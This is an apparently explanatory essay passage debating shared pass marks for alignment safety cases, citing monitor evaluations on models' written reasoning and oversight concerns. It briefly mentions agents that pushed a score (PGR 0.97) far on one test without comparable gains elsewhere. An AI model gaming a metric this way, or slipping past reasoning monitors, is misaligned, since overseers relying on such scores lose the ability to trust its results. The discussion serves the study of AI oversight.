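*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) raises a broader objection to alignment safety cases. It argues that safety-critical industries use safety cases throughout a system's life to reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a finished system. Setting pass marks before training and adding a mid-term exam would partly address this objection.

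### The argument over shared thresholds

Supporters of shared scores want to compare methods and abandon the bad ones. OpenAI released its tests of how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, and hopes other developers will report the same scores so that people can follow them over time. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, UK AISI's Jacob Pfau proposes turning the assumptions in a safety case into clean evaluations that many teams can attempt in parallel. A pass mark also makes it easier to abandon a bad method, because without one its developers can always ask for more time.

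Critics worry that researchers will choose tasks that suit the metric. UK AISI acknowledges that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually well suited to alignment methods and so hide their failures. It also says researchers tend to focus on problems that are tractable or theoretically appealing and neglect others that matter. Attaching money to a threshold would probably strengthen that tendency. A score can also rise far on one test without a comparable gain elsewhere, as happened with the agents that raised PGR to 0.97.

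Supporters can reply that this is a reason to design better exams. An outside group can choose the tasks after the developers have committed to a method, and replace them once teams have used them. People can also interpret vague goals to suit themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as good.

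Critics reply that even hidden tasks need an answer key, so they still leave out tasks without one, which are the ones scalable oversight is meant for. A number chosen too early may also be arbitrary. In its 2024 sketches of safety cases, Anthropic declined to set a target risk threshold because that would depend heavily on information it didn't yet have. Once a number is official, a company in a hurry to release a model may treat passing as permission to release it.

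The critics are right about using scores to approve methods, but their case against using scores to stop methods is weaker. If a method can't beat a simple baseline on a fair, gradable test, there is little reason to expect it to succeed on harder work, so funders can reasonably stop supporting it. A pass justifies only a harder test or a limited trial, which is why none of the three illustrations above leads directly to unsupervised use.
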